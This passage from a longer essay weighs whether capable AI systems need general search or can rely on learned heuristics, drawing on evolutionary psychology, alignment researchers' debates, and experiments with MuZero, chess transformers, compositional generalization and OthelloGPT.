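The counting argument rules out a table of stored answers because the number of situations grows exponentially, but the number of plans does too. A planner with $b$ options at each step who looks $d$ steps ahead has $b^d$ plans to choose from. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) imagine a person who can do any of 100 things each minute, a number they think is far too low. That person has 10,000 possible sequences for the first two minutes, a trillion for the first six, and $100^{60}$, or $10^{120}$, for an hour.

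Suppose a computer could check a billion of these plans per second:

| Minutes planned | Number of plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10^{10}$ | 10 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes |
| 7 | $10^{14}$ | 28 hours |
| 8 | $10^{16}$ | 116 days |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 3,200 years |

A computer a million times faster would get only three minutes further in the same time.

So trying every plan is as hopeless as storing every answer, and a planner needs a way to narrow its options. If heuristics left it only two sensible actions each minute, an hour would still allow $2^{60}$ plans, which would take the computer 37 years to check. But if the planner could also plan six ten-minute stretches separately, it would have only $6 \times 2^{10} = 6{,}144$ to check. Nearly all of the reduction from $10^{120}$ comes from knowing which actions are sensible and where the hour can be divided.

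Rohin Shah made a similar point in a discussion with Wentworth. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might well compare ten plans, or a million, but then coming up with those plans is most of the work. Another participant agreed, but pointed out that choosing among decent plans still helps a lot. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 standard deviations better, so the first 100 plans help much more than the next 9,900.

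### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

Tooby and Cosmides used the explosion in the number of possible plans to argue against general-purpose mechanisms. Many social scientists had assumed that the human mind starts out as a general learning device and gets its content from culture. Tooby and Cosmides thought that such a mind could never find the tiny fraction of behaviors that keep a person alive, and that evolution must have supplied many specialized mechanisms, such as those for recognizing faces, learning grammar and avoiding sex with relatives.

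They reason that the more kinds of situations a mechanism covers, the less those situations have in common, and the fewer assumptions can be built into it. A frog can catch flies using a simple bug detector in its eye because insects share features that objects in general don't. A mechanism that had to work in every conceivable situation could rely only on what is true in all of them, which is almost nothing. It would need extra computation to make up for the missing assumptions, and the amount needed would grow exponentially.

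The alignment argument says that a system needs general search because there are too many possible situations to store a response to each. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a system needs specialized knowledge because there are too many possible plans to search through without it. Both are right about the numbers, so neither a pure lookup table nor a search that uses no knowledge of its problem would work. But neither argument rules out a system that combines specialized knowledge with general search. Tooby and Cosmides expected minds to contain some general methods, since a mind with specialized mechanisms can use general ones as well.

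The philosopher Richard Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, replied that "domain-general" can mean two things. It can describe a mechanism that isn't dedicated to one kind of problem, or one that also has no specialized knowledge. The explosion is a problem only for the second kind. Samuels proposed a "Library Model", in which general reasoning mechanisms use innate bodies of knowledge about things like physical objects, numbers and other people's minds. This knowledge can narrow the options as well as a specialized mechanism could. He thinks the argument shows, at most, that the mind is not a blank slate. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014), in *From computers to cultivation*, also conclude that the explosion doesn't rule out the alternatives to a mind made of specialized mechanisms.

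AlphaZero is built much like Samuels's library. The same tree search plays Go, chess and shogi, and a network trained separately for each game supplies the knowledge. So the library in Samuels's reply makes general search feasible, but only when it contains something useful about the problem. AlphaZero's chess network would be no help in a game with different pieces and a different aim.

In 2000, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different problem for specialized mechanisms. Suppose people have a mechanism for spotting cheats in social exchanges. Something must first recognize, often from subtle cues, that a social exchange is going on. *The Mind Almost Works That Way* quotes Fodor's doubts that another specialized mechanism, with access to only limited information, could do this reliably. That mechanism would also need something to switch it on, which leads to a regress. *Fodor on Cognition,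 Modularity, and Adaptationism* (Okasha, 2003) rejects much of Fodor's case but agrees that a mind shaped by evolution needn't consist mostly of specialized mechanisms. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker defends the view of the mind as a set of evolved computational organs and thinks Fodor's arguments are flawed.

Fodor's problem affects general reasoners as well as specialized mechanisms. A system with a million heuristics has to work out which ones apply to a new problem, and a general reasoner with a library has to find the right book. In both cases, recognizing the kind of problem may be harder than solving it.

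### Making heuristics to order

Wentworth responds to the explosion by arguing that a planner doesn't need a heuristic ready for every problem, because it can make new heuristics by problem relaxation.

Suppose someone stands at a junction in a maze and knows that the exit is 8 meters due east. Corridors lead off in all four directions. The person first ignores the walls and uses the straight-line distance to the exit as the estimate $h$ in the A* score $f = g + h$:

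| Corridor | Length ($g$) | Straight line from its end to the exit ($h$) | Score ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5 m | 3 m | 8 |
| North | 6 m | 10 m | 16 |
| West | 7 m | 15 m | 22 |
| South | 15 m | 17 m | 32 |

With the walls back in place, A* first tries the east corridor, which has the lowest score, and reaches a dead end. It then tries the north corridor, which turns east and runs another 8 meters to a corner 6 meters directly north of the exit. The score there is $14 + 6 = 20$, still lower than the 22 for going west, so A* continues from the corner and reaches the exit after a total of 20 meters. It can stop there because any route that starts west is at least 22 meters long and any route that starts south is at least 32. Without the estimate, it would always have extended the shortest route so far and explored beyond the ends of the west and south corridors before reaching the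 exit.

The person didn't have to learn this heuristic from earlier mazes, but did have to know which constraint to drop. Dropping the requirement to end at the exit would make the problem even easier, but the solution would be to stand still. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since following it seems to require some prior sense of how problems are put together.

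The guidance can also be weak. In this maze the estimate favored a dead end at first, and in a maze with many more walls, the straight-line distance might be a poor guide to which corridor to take. Sometimes the relaxed problem is itself hard. If the person has to collect coins scattered around the maze, ignoring the walls still leaves the planner to find the shortest tour of the coins. The number of possible orders grows from 120 for five coins to about $3 \times 10^{64}$ for fifty. The planner would have to relax the problem again, perhaps by considering only the distance to the farthest coin, and each relaxation discards more of what made the original problem difficult.

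A planner can also reuse old heuristics if, as Wentworth thinks, they depend more on the environment than on the goal. If someone moves the exit, straight-line distance is just as good an estimate as before. Wentworth's explanation is that all problems in an environment share constraints. Ours include the laws of physics, human laws, and limits on how fast a person can move and how much money they have. He expects the same few constraints to be the main obstacles to many goals, so a heuristic that focuses on them will usually be useful. He also thinks that distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a small number of summary quantities, and that a planner can improve these whatever its goal.

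Shah thought that A* heuristics are extremely specific to the setting and the goal, and that they would have to become even more specialized for A* to do more than it can today. He asked why training wouldn't build in shortcuts for a system's goal if the system has only one. Wentworth replied that a recursive search has many different subgoals, even if the system has only one final goal. Shah accepted that his objection doesn't clearly apply to such a system, but he still expected trained systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

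The maze supports both of them. Straight-line distance works as a heuristic for any exit, but it had to be changed when the goal became collecting coins. How well a heuristic carries over depends on how different the new goal is, and Wentworth's examples, such as planning a meeting instead of a shopping trip, are fairly similar to each other. In another comment on the essay, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested that researchers could test an agent's generality by checking whether it produces new heuristics when it needs them or keeps reusing the same few. He expects an agent that can produce them to do far better on new tasks.

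### What a search has to know

Search needs more than good heuristics to cope with new problems. Hubinger and colleagues claimed that search helps a system generalize. Shah replied that this is true only if the system can accurately determine its options, what would follow from each, and how good those consequences would be. He thought it was extremely unclear whether a search learned in training could do all three well enough.

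In the hash game, a program has an exact description of all three, so search produces perfect play from any starting string, including one nobody has seen.

*Search for Concepts* (2022) sets up a more practical problem of this kind. Its method describes each image in a large collection as an arrangement of visual elements from a learned dictionary. It looks for the dictionary and the arrangements that minimize

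$$\sum_k \lVert I^k - \tilde{I}^k \rVert^2,$$

where $I^k$ is an image and $\tilde{I}^k$ is the version rebuilt from the elements. Optimizing everything at once is infeasible, because there are too many dimensions and some of the choices are all-or-nothing. Once the dictionary is fixed, however, each image has its own separate term in the sum, so the method can work on one image at a time. It alternates between improving the arrangements and improving the dictionary.

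A network trained to map an image directly to an arrangement would be faster, but its answer for an unusual image would depend on what it had learned from other images. Direct optimization can compare each proposed arrangement with the image itself, even an unusual one. But if the dictionary lacks an element that the image needs, no arrangement will be correct, and the search can only return the best one available.

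Outside such problems, a new situation can affect any of the three things on Shah's list. Someone has already simplified the problem for a game program by giving it a list of legal moves, each of which changes the position in a meaningful way. A robot that had to choose a separate movement for every motor each millisecond would face far more options and need much longer plans.

A planner's predictions get less accurate the further ahead it looks. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) notes that planning algorithms use a world model to make many predictions in a row and that errors add up quickly. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 steps of a prediction are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

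Misjudging the value of plans can make search useless or harmful. Suppose again that plan quality follows a bell curve, and that the planner's estimates of quality have a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth. If it picks the plan that looks best out of 100, the average gain over a random choice is $2.5\rho$ standard deviations. That is 2 standard deviations if $\rho$ is 0.8 and nothing if $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is negative, the planner does worse on average than a random choice would, and the more plans it compares, the worse it does. A new situation can lower $\rho$ without any sign to the planner that its estimates have become less reliable.

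### Adding and removing planning

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes to MuZero, an agent from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero learns a world model and runs a Monte Carlo tree search on it. The search chooses the agent's actions, both in training and afterward, and its results also serve as training targets for the network that suggests actions. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including the video game Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and the control of simulated bodies. They scored a randomly initialized network as 0% and the full agent as 100%:

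| What the agent used tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search found good actions and the network learned to suggest them, a process called amortized optimization. Afterward, the network did nearly as well by itself. Search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, but it helped only a little in most of the other tasks. More search wasn't always better. With 625 simulated continuations per action, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points below the full agent's usual level.

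Those tests used the same tasks as training. To study planning on new problems, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and then tested them on mazes they hadn't seen. With the learned world model, extra search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that.

One possible explanation is that the learned model made bad predictions in new mazes, so the researchers replaced it with the game's own simulator, whose predictions are exact. This helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores leveled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the test mazes, and they fell again at 3,125 simulations. The agent still relied on a network trained on other mazes to suggest actions and estimate how promising each position was.

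Hamrick and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of concentrating on those the network suggests. Sokoban has five possible actions, so with five simulations the agent looks at each once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Even with the true simulator, this agent did much worse than one that simply followed the network's suggestions. The researchers think the value estimates were poor for actions the network would rarely take, so considering every action gave the agent more chances to choose one it had overrated.

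*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) compares two kinds of novelty. In procedural generalization, the environment's layout and appearance are new, but its rules and rewards are essentially the same. In task generalization, the environment behaves as before, but the agent gets rewards for something else.

For procedural generalization, they used 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on others, with scores scaled so that 1 was the highest possible:

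| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| No world model and no planning | 0.36 |
| Learns a world model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero, which plans with its model | 0.50 |
| MuZero with extra training in predicting its own future internal states | 0.64 |

Learning a model raised the score by 0.09 even when the agent didn't use the model to plan, and planning with it added another 0.05. The extra prediction training added 0.14, more than either. Anand and colleagues examined agents with a related kind of extra training and found that the agents' world models represented details such as the locations of characters and enemies more accurately. Extra prediction training of this sort barely helped when there were only ten training levels, so the agents needed varied experience to learn a model that worked on new levels.

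Task generalization was much harder. The agents controlled a simulated robot arm, trained on either 10 or 45 tasks, and then attempted new ones without further training:

| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No planning | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 45 | No planning | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |

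The planning agent did better in both cases, but it still failed at most of the new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that its world model was biased toward the training tasks, since all its data came from those tasks. They also ran tests in which the agents could practice the new tasks. They suspect that the main difficulty in those tests may have been finding out what earned rewards, which an agent must know before it can tell which plans are good.

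This test is harder than Wentworth's claim requires, because he assumes that a general-purpose search receives its new goal as an input. On simpler tasks, where only the goal's position was new, both agents were perfect or nearly perfect. The agent without planning generalized about as well as MuZero, although MuZero learned more steadily and from less data.

MuZero is a small agent by current standards, and in these experiments it trained on one game or one family of tasks at a time. A system with broader knowledge could gain more from planning. But planning would still require predictions and value estimates, and in MuZero both come from learned functions that don't search. Search helps such an agent in a new situation only to the extent that those functions are accurate there. Hamrick and colleagues also point out that if an agent's value estimates and suggested actions carry over to new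 settings, it is unclear whether the agent needs a world model to generalize at all.

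## How learned heuristics handle unseen combinations

MuZero did nearly as well on many of its tasks with its search switched off, because learned functions supplied most of its skill. Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that good enough learned functions could make search unnecessary, at least for realistic tasks. He thought that with enough capacity and training time, say all the computing resources in the world, a network could learn a very large bundle of heuristics that played chess well. He still expected the best player at any given level of compute to combine such a network with search, since anyone can add a hand-written tree search to it. But if a trained network turned out to be running something like a tree search itself, he suspected that the same training would make a larger network stop searching.

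Evan Hubinger replied that this was a matter of degree. In his view, heuristics do fairly well even in a diverse environment, and a system does better as it adds more optimization. Shah found it plausible that such systems would have broad skills that carry over to fairly new domains, but no separate part that holds a goal. An experimenter would then find no separate goal to edit. Shah said that this might make the systems safer or more dangerous.

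Some researchers go further and propose that neural networks work entirely by heuristics. In their account, each layer contains many small rules whose outputs feed the rules in later layers, and the network generalizes by combining rules in ways that never occurred in training. The proposal's weakness, which its defenders admit, is that a large enough set of heuristics can reproduce any behavior. The proposal is therefore compatible with every prediction about future AI.

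A system can use heuristics and still search. For example, adding up the value of the pieces on a chessboard is a heuristic. If a network applies that rule to a thousand possible future positions and picks the move that leads to the best one, it is searching, even though no single step is a search. Heuristics are therefore an alternative to search only if the system as a whole gets its answer without comparing candidates.

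### Solving problems in advance

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains why a system might rely on heuristics even when search would work. It compares direct optimization, which works out each answer when the problem arrives, with amortized optimization, which learns a function from problems already solved. Suppose a search takes ten seconds per problem and a learned function takes a hundredth of a second. Producing a million solved problems for the function to learn from would take ten million seconds of search. Leaving aside training time, the function would recover those seconds after about a million uses, and each later use would save almost ten seconds.

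A tree search needs only the rules of chess and enough compute to play arbitrarily well, and it can find moves unlike any it has made before. An amortized player has to be trained on millions of games, and how well it plays in an unfamiliar position depends entirely on how well its learned function generalizes. According to Conjecture, current networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data, and this is probably true of learned functions in general.

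The essay's example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. No such book exists in the training data. A model that had learned to predict today's text perfectly would write what people today imagine the book might contain, and making it a better predictor wouldn't help.

This argument applies to models that learn only to imitate, and even they can outperform the people they imitate. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier work in which a transformer learned to predict moves from a large collection of chess games and then played better than any single player in the collection. It had averaged out individual players' mistakes and combined their different strengths. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the players make, which limits how much a model can improve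 on them this way.

Conjecture expects advanced AI to use mostly amortized optimization and some direct optimization, much like people, who plan mainly when a problem is new and they have the energy.

### Combining rules instead of listing cases

The simplest agent made of heuristics recognizes which of several situations it is in and carries out the response stored for it. For example, a program that steers a lunar lander could have one thruster setting for when the landing pad is to the left, another for when it is to the right, and a third for when it is directly below.

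Some alignment researchers have argued that such an agent could become extremely capable if its stored responses were powerful subroutines, such as ones for proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris. But finding the fastest route usually involves search, so the example supports the claim that a capable agent can lack a single overarching search, but not that it can do without search.

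An agent that only switches between cases also can't handle many combinations, since it needs a case for each. It does better if each feature, such as the lander's height or tilt, has its own rule for how much to add to each thruster. As with house prices, the lander can then respond sensibly to new combinations to the extent that the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others.

Rules can also work in sequence. Suppose one layer of a network has learned which city each of 1,000 landmarks is in, and a later layer has learned 20 facts about each of 100 cities, such as its country and main language. That makes 3,000 stored facts. By using one rule after the other, the network can answer 20,000 questions, such as what language people speak around a landmark, even if nearly all of them are new to it. But if the facts about cities are in an earlier layer than the facts about landmarks,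 a single forward pass can't combine them.

### Tests on held-out combinations

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data made by applying simple, well-defined functions in sequence, then tested them on compositions that weren't in the training data. The workshop version of the paper, *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, reports that the transformers generalized to exponentially many new functions or more. For example, if a task has five steps and there are four functions to choose from at each step, a network that has learned those 20 functions could in principle do $4^5 = 1{,}024$ tasks.

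Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether a network needs a special design to do this. They trained a plain network instead of a transformer. Each task combined a few modules out of a fixed set, and the network had to compute

$$f_z(x) = \Omega \,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a list of input numbers, $\Theta_k$ is the grid of numbers that makes up module $k$, and $z_k$ is the strength of that module in the task. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ converts the result into an output. The ReLU step makes the effect of one module depend on which others are present, so the problem is harder than pricing a house from separate features.

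There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32, before counting the different strengths. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks, and up to 99.9% in one set of runs. The networks did better on held-out tasks as the total number of tasks grew and as the networks got larger. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

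On new tasks that combined up to 3 of 16 modules, the networks' answers matched the correct ones almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 1.00) when the input named the modules, either as a list of numbers or in words. When the networks had to infer the task from examples, $R^2$ was 0.97.

A larger network could have used its extra capacity to memorize more tasks, so it is notable that size helped. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a general solution takes far less room. To approximate every task in a family with $M$ modules to within an error of $\varepsilon$, a network needs on the order of

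$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

neurons. Doubling the number of modules therefore at most doubles the size of the network, while the number of tasks with six modules grows by a factor of about 64. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

The training tasks still had to cover the modules well. If a module never appeared in training, the network generally failed on tasks that used it, and if it appeared only rarely, performance dropped noticeably. The networks also failed when the modules formed two groups that never appeared together. In that case, several sets of modules fit the training data equally well but give different answers when a task mixes the groups. Search wouldn't solve this, because even a system that could consider every possible answer couldn't tell which was right.

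Research on images supports the same conclusion. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of concept combinations that appeared in training. They found that models need more diverse data, not just more of it, to handle new combinations. Two widely used pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

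Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, explain in detail how one kind of network produces new combinations. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. It learns to do this from training pictures with noise added to them. Given a noisy picture $y$, the best possible guess at the original is a weighted average of the training pictures $x_i$:

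$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\lVert y - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Pictures that look more like $y$ get more weight. As the noise shrinks, one of them gets nearly all the weight, so a perfectly trained model could only reproduce its training pictures.

Real models produce new pictures because they fall short of this ideal in two ways. A convolutional network computes each pixel using only the patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Each region can therefore match a patch from a different training picture, and from a different place in it. If a picture had ten regions and each could independently take any of 1,000 patches, there would be $10^{30}$ possible pictures.

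Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to predict the particular pictures that trained networks would produce. On four standard image collections, the median $r^2$ between the predicted pictures and the networks' actual outputs was between 0.94 and 0.96. It was about 0.77 for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other.

This is unusually good evidence for the heuristics view, because the theory accounts for the new pictures almost completely and includes no step that compares possible pictures. It also explains why diffusion models draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, a notorious failure that Kamb and Ganguli point out. Each patch may look like part of a finger next to another finger, but the number of fingers depends on the whole hand. In a later talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb traces such errors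 to rules that use too small an area of the picture.

Plans can fail for a similar reason. When Benito had to house 13 people in two days, each booking could look sensible while the whole plan went over budget or left someone without a bed. Heuristics that evaluate one part of a plan at a time will miss these problems unless another heuristic tracks the totals.

### Chess without a built-in search

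Hubinger and colleagues made the testable suggestion that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. In the online discussion of their 2019 paper, Hubinger said he believed that AlphaZero's network played at about International Master level without its tree search. He suspected that the network already did some searching internally.

Five years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a much stronger network of this kind (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. For every legal move in each position, they had Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate from the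 position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

To play chess, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score. It never works out what the opponent might reply. In blitz games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorized positions can't explain the result.

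Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament against other programs. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same design, can play with or without their tree search because each has one output that suggests moves and another that evaluates positions. The Stockfish in the table also produced the training data.

| Player | How it picks a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
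|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network suggests a move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Network evaluates the result of each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Network scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Network suggests a move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Network evaluates the result of each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
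| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish | Tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |

A program that scores about 30 legal moves and plays the best one is searching in the narrow sense, though only one move deep. The rows in which a network outputs a move directly are a cleaner test. Leela's network reaches 2292 this way, almost the same rating as the transformer. So a network can play strong chess without a separate program to compare moves.

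Tree search still makes a large difference, adding 440 points to Leela's best rating without search and 478 to AlphaZero's. The transformer finished 412 points behind the Stockfish engine it learned from, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. These results refute the claim that strong chess requires built-in search, but the strongest chess may still require it.

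The transformer also depended on search, both in training and in play. Its training scores came from Stockfish's search of each position, so its training was amortized optimization. In play, the network had trouble finishing games. Its training data scored every forced win at 100%, so it might start on a checkmate in three moves, switch to a different plan on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed certain to win.

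Strong play doesn't show what the network computes, so it can't settle whether Hubinger and colleagues were right. One clue is that among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. The extra layers could be looking ahead at possible replies or running longer chains of heuristics. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

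### Unfamiliar positions and rules

A chess player that relies on narrow heuristics should do badly in positions unlike its training data. Mészáros and colleagues tested this on a transformer of the same size. They trained it on the same positions, but only to name Stockfish's best move, so it chose a move in a single forward pass without scoring the alternatives. It could name illegal moves. They removed about 2.5 million positions from its training data that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on same-colored squares.

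They then gave the network positions of the kinds they had removed, and even stranger ones. Some came from Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The strangest had only the two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
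| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network rarely made illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, and its mistakes were subtle. Every illegal move involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because doing so would expose its own king to attack. The network made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

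Choosing good moves was harder, although the percentages are an imperfect measure of this. A puzzle usually has only one good move, while many opening moves are about equally good, so the network can choose a different move from Stockfish in a Chess960 starting position and still play well. Its move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time, but that means little because the researchers count only about 12 moves that either player would realistically consider there. The network failed more clearly in the positions full of knights. Each knight moves as usual, but the network had learned nothing useful about what 15 of them can do together.

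Whole games give a better measure. In a tournament of standard chess, the network was rated 115 points above Stockfish at its third-lowest skill level, equivalent to scoring about two thirds of the points against it. In Chess960, it was rated 124 points below the same opponent, equivalent to about one third of the points. But on Lichess its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human players also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so Chess960 weakens them too. Stockfish calculates its moves the same way from any starting position.

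The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. It still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last in the tournament, behind five weakened versions of the search program Fairy-Stockfish. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. On Lichess, it was better than only 8% of Horde players.

The comparison is unfair to heuristics because the network had no input through which anyone could tell it that the goal had changed. It therefore doesn't show that search can handle new rules and heuristics can't. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, since it is built to checkmate a king. Fairy-Stockfish can play it because its programmers gave it the rules. The advantage of search here is that a person can give a program new rules and its search will use them at once, which is what Wentworth means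 by retargetability.

The network was also a fairly weak player, with a Lichess rating of 1550, which is about average and far below that of Ruoss and colleagues' network. A stronger network without search might adapt better. Still, this network's results fit a pattern in the other experiments. It lost strength in Chess960, which rearranges familiar pieces under familiar rules, but could still play. It mostly failed at Horde, which changes what counts as winning.

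### Longer routes

Finding a route seems to require search more clearly than recognizing a good chess move does. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to give the shortest route between two points on a grid with some links blocked. The transformers had to write the route as a series of compass directions, with no reasoning beforehand.

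The network first trained on long random walks on all the maps, including the test maps. It then trained on shortest routes on only one map, which had 2,000 points. The network had therefore had a chance to learn the layout of each "new" map, but had never trained on shortest routes there. On these maps, it found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training.

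Success depended most on how many of the training map's points appeared in the training questions. Once enough of them did, adding more pairings of the same points made little difference. Training on more questions with one solution each led to 94% success, compared with 82% for fewer questions with 32 different solutions each. As in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, a network that has learned the parts well needs to see only a small share of the combinations.

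Tong and colleagues think the network learned a rule like "move to a neighboring point that is closer to the destination". This rule works on any map whose layout the network knows, and it doesn't involve comparing routes. If they are right, the network solved new route problems with a heuristic.

Success fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map where the network had learned to find shortest routes. One possible reason is that a long route gives the network more chances to make a mistake. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves, both short enough to be familiar, and had the network solve them separately.

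| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Found a shortest route | 77% | 53% |
| Solved both halves separately | 85% | 80% |
| Found the whole route when it could solve both halves | 81% | 59% |

The network could solve both halves of most long routes, but it often failed to combine them on the longest ones. A planner that broke problems into subproblems, as Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to do, would have solved nearly all of these by going to the midpoint first. The network had no such method, or at least didn't use it.

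The network did better at every route length when it produced ten routes and the shortest was kept, but its results still got worse as routes got longer. This is a simple form of search, and it helps only if at least one of the ten routes is good. Further training by trial and error, which rewarded each correct route, never beat the best results of ordinary training. Adding slightly longer routes to the training data worked much better. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Adding many more short routes hardly helped, and adding 80-step routes made the results worse.

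A problem can also be new because it is longer, even if it has no new points or rules. The network then has to apply what it knows more times in a row. A* can handle this because it repeats the same step until it reaches the destination, but search that a network learns in training may not work that way. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained to search graphs had learned a general way of joining paths, and they too broke down soon after the distances exceeded those in training. So failing on longer problems doesn't show that a network lacks search, and replacing its heuristics with learned search wouldn't necessarily help.

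## What networks that generalize compute inside

Researchers also study a network's internal activity, because watching it solve new problems doesn't reveal how it solves them. They train probes to read information from this activity, such as a planned move. In a causal intervention, they change the activity and see whether the output changes to match, which tests whether the network uses that information.

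### Othello and arithmetic

In the board game Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change sides. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board, but a probe can read from its activity which player holds each square, even in games that were not in the training data. If experimenters edit the activity until the probe's output shows a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the layout of the board.

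jylin, JackS and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, investigated how the network works out the board. Their best guess is that it uses many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule applies when someone plays at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it makes the network lean toward assigning B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

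The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. For 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron (a single unit of the network) in one of three layers that responded almost only to that pattern or to others that allow the same move. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by just 1.5 percentage points on average, so the network doesn't depend much on any one of them. Each rule needs only a few squares to match, so the rules also work in games the network has never seen. The network's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 moves.

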